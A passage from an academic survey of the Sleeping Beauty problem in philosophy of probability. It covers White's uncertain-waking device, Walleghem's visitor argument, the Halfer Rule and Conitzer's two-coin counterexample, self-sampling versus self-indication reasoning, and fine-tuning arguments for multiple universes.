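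Ackermans does not discuss White's device, but it is easy to add. Suppose the device wakes Beauty with chance c whenever the experimenters activate it. While she is dreaming, her credence that she will wake today is 3c/4, and her credence that she will wake today and the coin landed Heads is c/4. When she wakes, ordinary updating from these earlier credences gives her a credence of 1/3 in Heads for every c.

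A follower of Lewis accepts this kind of updating, and so has to reject the dreaming credences to keep 1/2. If Lucid Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 in the dream and independent of the day, she can wake with a credence of 1/2 only if she was already certain in the dream that it was Monday, and that certainty is plainly unreasonable.

Like Dorr's argument of 2002, this result has to transfer to the original story. Ackermans argues that the only extra thing Lucid Beauty knows after waking is that she dreams on both mornings, which is no evidence about the coin. Neither Elga nor Lewis says that the original Beauty has no dreams. The transfer is more secure than Dorr's in one respect, because Dorr's Beauty notices the absence of a flood of memories she could have had, whereas Lucid Beauty would have slept on if nobody had woken her. But Lucid Beauty is still conscious for a while on Heads-Tuesday,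 and a halfer who thinks this matters can accept 1/3 for her and 1/2 for a Beauty who doesn't dream.

### Walleghem's visitor

In the 2024 paper, Walleghem introduces a second person, Prince Probability, who knows the plan but not what day it is. His credence in Heads is 1/2 before he visits the laboratory, where he may find Beauty awake or asleep. If each waking lasts one hour, she is awake for one of the experiment's 48 hours after Heads and two after Tails, so he is twice as likely to find her awake if the coin landed Tails. Finding her awake lowers his credence in Heads to 1/3, and finding her asleep raises it to about 0.505. Walleghem adds that Beauty seems to learn nothing about the coin from the Prince's visit, which suggests that her credence was already 1/3 before he came in.

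Walleghem replies to White that "awake at least once" (W) differs from "awake now". In the original problem, the prince knows W before he opens the door, and his credence in Heads is still 1/2. It falls to 1/3 only when he finds Beauty awake. The distinction is Horgan's, but the prince example gives W a clear role when c is below 1. If the prince is told W outside the door, his credence in Heads becomes 1/(3 − c). When he then finds Beauty awake, it falls to 1/3, whatever the value of c. White's formula is correct for a person who knows W but doesn't yet know whether Beauty is awake now.

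The prince is also genuinely uncertain beforehand about what he will find, so Pust's objections to Horgan do not apply to his calculation. The argument is weakest in its step from his credence to Beauty's. Suppose he visits once, at a random time. He is twice as likely to find Beauty awake on Tails as on Heads. A halfer who reasons as White does will have Beauty conditionalize on his finding her awake at some point, and her credence in Heads will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 when he appears. She and the prince then agree, and their agreement does not require her credence to have been 1/3 beforehand. To this halfer, the visit is evidence about the coin, just as the drizzle was. Walleghem assumes that it isn't, and needs Dorr's weather case, or something like it, to support that assumption.

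Other versions avoid this weakness. In the 2026 thesis, Walleghem notes that Neal, Stalnaker and Horgan had already used onlookers whom the experimenters wake on both days. Russell uses a similar bystander, who is awake on both days and can't tell which day it is. Beauty knows that he will be there whenever she wakes, so she learns nothing new from his presence. Before he sees whether she wakes, he actually holds Horgan's four credences of 1/4. When he sees her wake, his credence in heads becomes 1/3, whatever the setting of White's device. A halfer has to explain why Beauty, who knows the same plan and observes the same waking, should believe something different.

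One possible explanation is that the bystander, unlike Beauty, could have observed her sleeping through the day, which would have favoured Heads. Russell replies that evidence can be one-sided. Suppose a man asks a friend to wake him tonight if he is popular and otherwise let him sleep. If he finds himself awake in the night, he has good evidence that he is popular, although he could not have found himself asleep and learned the opposite.

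## Halfer rules, observer selection and many universes

White's halfer has Beauty conditionalize on W when she wakes. That leaves open how she should divide her credence between Monday and Tuesday, and what she should do if she learns the day. Meacham, in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* (2008), proposes a rule that covers all of this. Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle had published essentially the same rule in 1993, which Meacham didn't know at first, but theirs doesn't settle how to divide a world's credence among the times within it.

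Under this rule, Beauty first drops every possible world that her evidence excludes and rescales her credences in the others, keeping their ratios. She then divides each world's credence among the times in that world at which she might be. Meacham compares credence to water in a tank with inner walls, where each cell is a world. Ruling out a time raises the water level only in its own cell, and water spills into the other cells only when a whole world is ruled out.

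In White's problem with c = 0.5, waking excludes the worlds in which Beauty sleeps throughout. After rescaling, the world where the coin lands Heads and she wakes has credence 0.4, which is White's figure. The three remaining Tails worlds have credence 0.2 each: she wakes on both days, on Monday only, or on Tuesday only. If she then learns that it is Monday, she excludes only the Tuesday-only world, so her credence in Heads rises to 0.4/0.8, or 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for every c. Followers of the rule are therefore double halfers, and they avoid the credence of 2/(4 − c) that Lewis's followers get.

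Double halfers have to give up the ordinary definition of conditional probability. Barlow's *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2025) shows why, using the original Sleeping Beauty problem. If Heads-Monday has probability 1/2, and Heads also has probability 1/2 conditional on Monday, then Tails-Monday must have probability 1/2, which leaves zero probability for Tuesday. A double halfer who thinks it might be Tuesday therefore needs a rule other than ordinary conditioning for updating when she learns the day.

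The rule also implies Dorr's weather result, because seeing drizzle excludes only the worlds in which Beauty never wakes to drizzle. Dorr reports that Meacham accepted this. Bradley reports in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* (2012) that Meacham modified his position in 2010.

### The two-coin counterexample

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, attacks the part of the rule that deals with worlds. In his example, the experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, whatever the result. They show her coin one on Monday and coin two on Tuesday. She cannot tell the coins apart, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. Conitzer asks how confident she should be that the two coins landed the same way.

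On Sunday, Beauty should give credence 1/4 to each of the four possible results, and so 1/2 to the coins matching. If she then wakes and sees Heads, her evidence excludes only the result in which both coins landed Tails. The Halfer Rule gives 1/3 to each of the other three. The coins match in only one of them, so her credence that they match falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees Tails.

Conitzer then has an experimenter tell her the day. If she has seen Heads and learns that it is Monday, coin one landed Heads and coin two could be either, so her credence in a match goes back to 1/2. The same happens if she learns that it is Tuesday. Before she hears the day, her credence is 1/3, even though she knows it will soon be 1/2 whichever day she hears. She doesn't sleep or forget anything in between. A thirder avoids this problem because her credence is already 1/2 before she hears the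 day. There are four equally likely wakings at which she could see Heads, and the coins match in two of them.

Dorr's Beauty, who knows how her credence will shift when she opens her eyes, has a similar problem. But Dorr's case concerns the probability of Heads in the disputed experiment, whereas Conitzer's Beauty wakes twice in every world. A halfer about the original problem may therefore have no reason to favor 1/3 in Conitzer's case.

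A second version also raises a problem for White's halfer. The experimenters wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed Heads. White's device works the same way after Tails when c = 0.5, since it makes two tries, each with an even chance of waking her. A halfer who conditionalizes on being awake at least once must give 1/3 to each of the three remaining results. The only reason to give double Heads more is that it contains two wakings, which is a thirder's reason. Double Heads is the only remaining match, so the halfer's credence in a match is 1/3. If it doesn't matter, when she wakes on a Heads day, whether the experimenters would also have woken her on a Tails day, then the halfer must also give a match 1/3 in the first version, which is very hard to defend.

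Conitzer suggests that halfers can avoid the problem by treating the present waking as a random draw from all of Beauty's wakings in the actual world. In the first version, a random waking is certain to show Heads if both coins landed Heads, and has an even chance of doing so if only one did, so the probability of two Heads is 1/2. In the second version, every waking is a Heads waking, so the answer is still 1/3. This approach keeps White's formula but gives up the Halfer Rule.

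John Pittard found, and accepts, an odd consequence of the random draw. Four people go to sleep, and the experimenters choose one at random to be the Waker. They wake the Waker three times that night, once with each of the others, and everyone forgets each waking. When two people find themselves awake together, in his view, each should have credence 1/4 that she is the Waker and 3/4 that the other one is. They disagree even though they can talk freely and have the same information. Conitzer adds that an outsider could make money by betting with both of them. Thirders give each of the two a probability of 1/2 of being the Waker.

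### Sampling from wakings and counting them

Conitzer's random draw is a case of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a principle from anthropic reasoning, which studies evidence that depends on there being an observer to have it. Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers, or wakings, that exist in your world. This group is your reference class. Under the rival self-indication assumption (SIA), your existing, or being awake, favours hypotheses in proportion to how many such observers or wakings they contain. Barlow associates SSA with halfers and SIA with thirders.

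Suppose that Beauty's reference class contains only the wakings in the experiment. In any world with at least one waking, every member of the class has exactly her evidence, so a randomly chosen member is certain to have it. In a world without wakings, nobody has it. SSA therefore rules out the worlds where she is never woken and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, which gives White's 1/(3 − c).

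SIA weights Heads and Tails by their expected numbers of wakings, c and 2c:

P(Heads) = (1/2 × c) / [(1/2 × c) + (1/2 × 2c)] = 1/3.

Barlow derives the thirder's answer without assuming SIA. In the argument, an outsider telephones Beauty's room on Monday and she answers. Both then know that it is Monday and that she is awake, and they can share anything else they know, so they should agree about the coin. In White's problem the outsider's credence in Heads is 1/2, because the device is equally likely to wake her on Monday either way. Barlow proves that the principle that they should agree, together with indifference between wakings in the same world, leads to the thirder's probabilities. These conflict with the halfer's unless the number of wakings, given that there are any, is fixed in advance, as it very nearly is when c is close to 0.

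But whether SSA favours the halfer depends on who else is in the reference class. *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), works this out for the original problem using observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's conscious life. If Beauty's reference class includes only the moments when she has just woken and doesn't know the day, her credence in Heads is 1/2. If it includes all her moments in Bostrom's version of the story, such as Monday afternoon when she knows the day, she has her present evidence in one of three moments after Heads and two of four after Tails, so her credence in Heads is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2), or 2/5. If it also includes the moments of a very large number of outsiders, her credence approaches 1/3.

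Bostrom's method extends easily to White's device. Let the class contain N other observer-moments, whose number doesn't depend on the coin or the device. One waking makes up 1/(N + 1) of the class, and two wakings make up 2/(N + 2). Weighting these shares by the probabilities of one and two wakings gives

P(Heads) = 1 / [3 − 2c/(N + 2)].

With N = 0 this is White's formula, and with N = 2 and c = 1 it is Bostrom's 2/5.

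| Other observer-moments in the class | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.339 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.343 | 0.335 |
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.334 |

With a hundred outsiders in the reference class, the value of c hardly affects Beauty's credence. White objected that the thirder's credence doesn't vary with c, but someone who rejects SIA and uses SSA with a wide reference class gets almost the same result. Beauty's credence varies much with c only if she leaves nearly everyone else out of her reference class.

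Bostrom warns against leaving everyone whose evidence differs from one's own out of the reference class. In a large enough universe, every possible experience occurs somewhere. Every hypothesis about such a universe would then make it certain that somebody has this evidence, so no observation could favor one hypothesis over another. Dorr cites the same problem against halfers who accept the weather result.

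Dorr says in a footnote that his own answer, 1/3, is exactly right only when the expected total quantity of conscious, minimally rational life in the universe doesn't depend on the toss. In ordinary cases one more waking makes a negligible difference to that total. But suppose that no other rational beings exist anywhere, and that Tails would double the total time for which Beauty is conscious. If she knows both of these things, Dorr thinks her credence in Heads should be 1/2. SSA gives the same answer when N = 0 and c = 1. By the same reasoning, White's 1/(3 − c) would be correct for a solitary Beauty who is conscious only during the experiment.

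A thirder who follows Dorr can reject SIA, and has a strong reason to. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) describes a "presumptuous philosopher" who hears that physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them, but the philosopher tells them not to bother, since by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom argues that Elga's reasoning leads to the same conclusion if we apply it to duplicates of Beauty as well as to her own wakings. Barlow acknowledges the problem but thinks that halfers face more immediate ones.

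### Bradley's one or two universes

Halfers have also used the generalized problem to link Beauty to cosmology. If gravity had been a bit stronger, the universe would have collapsed just after the Big Bang, and if it had been a bit weaker, molecules could never have formed. Life also seems to require many other physical constants to be close to their actual values. Some philosophers take this fine-tuning as evidence that there are many universes with different constants, since at least one is more likely to suit life if there are many.

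Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, models the argument with two hypotheses, one universe or two, each with a prior credence of 1/2. Each universe independently has chance b of suiting life. The probability that at least one does is b if there is one universe and 1 − (1 − b)² if there are two. These are the probabilities of W given Heads and given Tails, with b in place of c. Conditionalizing on the fact that some universe suits life gives the single-universe hypothesis a credence of 1/(3 − b).

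Bradley had already used the parallel against thirders in his dissertation, *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (2007). He suggests that they confuse the original problem, where Beauty is certain to wake, with the case where she might not, in which waking does support Tails. This diagnosis is not very convincing. On Bradley's own view, the credence in Heads in the uncertain case only approaches 1/3 as the chance of waking approaches zero, so the confused thirder would have to be imagining a device that hardly ever wakes Beauty. Elga's lemmas also make no use of the possibility that Beauty sleeps through the experiment.

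Bradley's other objection is that thirders should have a higher credence in Tails when c is below 1. He argues that whatever reason Beauty has for favouring Tails in the original problem, she has even more reason when waking is uncertain. If her credence in Tails was 2/3 before, "it must be even more than 2/3" now.

White's own formula puts the credence in Tails at (2 − c)/(3 − c), which is 0.5 at c = 1, 0.6 at c = 0.5 and 0.655 at c = 0.1, and is always below 2/3. Bradley could reply that his claim is conditional, and that a thirder who starts with too high a credence in Tails must end up with a higher one. Taken literally, this means multiplying the thirder's odds of 2 to 1 by the support from W. At c = 0.5 that support is a factor of 1.5, which raises the odds to 3 to 1 and the credence in Tails to 0.75. But Tails accounts for only 60% of the runs in which Beauty wakes and two thirds of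 the wakings.

The multiplication counts the second Tails waking twice. In Horgan's calculation, the thirder's factor of 2 at c = 1 comes entirely from learning that today is a waking day, and this factor shrinks as the support from W grows. A thirder who accepts that calculation is not committed to a credence in Tails above 2/3. Bradley's charge has more force against Elga, who needs to give an explanation but does not need to raise his credence.

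### "This universe" and "today"

White rejects the cosmological half of Bradley's parallel, arguing in *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes* (2000) that fine-tuning does not support many universes. *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* traces the objection to Ian Hacking, who raised it in 1987 against John Wheeler's theory of an oscillating universe, and credits White with a particularly detailed version.

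Hacking called the mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy. Someone walks into a room just as a pair of dice lands on double six, and concludes there have probably been many other rolls. But this roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many others there were. White makes the same point about our universe, which he names Alpha. Our evidence is that Alpha suits life, not merely that some universe does. On his account, the chance that Alpha suits life is b whether or not there is another universe, so a prior credence of 1/2 in a single universe should stay at 1/2.

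This may be inconsistent with what White did six years later. W is also a "some" claim, that Beauty is awake on some day of the experiment. Her more specific evidence is that she is awake today. Replacing W with this more specific claim, as Horgan recommends, leads to 1/3. Bradley sets out both the general and the specific claims, for days and for universes, but he does so to defend his own account and doesn't accuse White of inconsistency.

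White could reply that the two cases differ in what can be named in advance. On Sunday Beauty can refer to Monday and Tuesday, and she has, for each day, a credence that the device will work then. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. The strongest thing she learns that she could have considered on Sunday is W, the claim that the device works on Monday or Tuesday. "Alpha suits life", by contrast, is about one particular universe, and in principle someone could have wondered about it beforehand. If conditionalization requires using the strongest claim learned that had an earlier credence, Beauty should conditionalize on W and we should conditionalize on "Alpha suits life".

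The problem is that nobody named Alpha in advance. We use the name for whichever universe we are in, and Beauty could equally make up a name for whichever day it is. Suppose instead that somebody had labelled the universes beforehand. Universe 1 exists in any case, Universe 2 exists only if there are two, and the inhabitants don't know which one they live in. They are then in Beauty's position, and White's 2006 method gives them a credence of 1/(3 − b) in a single universe, which is the conclusion he rejected in 2000. If they learn that they live in Universe 1, they can update directly on the fact that it suits life, and their credence returns to 1/2. So White's argument works only if "Alpha", like "Universe 1", names something that exists on both hypotheses.

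Bradley denies that it does. He argues that the more universes there are, the more likely it is that one of them is Alpha. If we could have existed only in Alpha, Alpha's existence would support many universes even more strongly than before. Because the chance b that a given universe is Alpha is tiny, his credence in a single universe comes out very close to 1/3, the thirder's answer, even though he is a halfer about Beauty.

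White's 2000 paper also contains material for a better defence, which doesn't depend on names. It discusses a case from P. J. McGrath in which you take a nap and ask to be woken only if a double six comes up. White agrees that being woken would then be evidence of many rolls, even though you could still point at the dice and say "this roll". He thinks our situation is more like that of a sleeper who has her own partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six. Rolls by other people's partners give her no extra chance of waking. Similarly, White holds that another universe that suited life would have contained other people and would not have given us another chance to exist.

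Beauty is like McGrath's sleeper, because a second activation of the device gives her a second chance to wake. White can therefore update on W in her case and refuse the corresponding update in ours, provided we could not have existed in another universe. Bradley sees no good reason to believe we couldn't have, since whatever conditions are sufficient for our existence might have been met in another universe. Even if White is right, Horgan's objection still applies, because Beauty knows both that she wakes at some point and that she is awake today.
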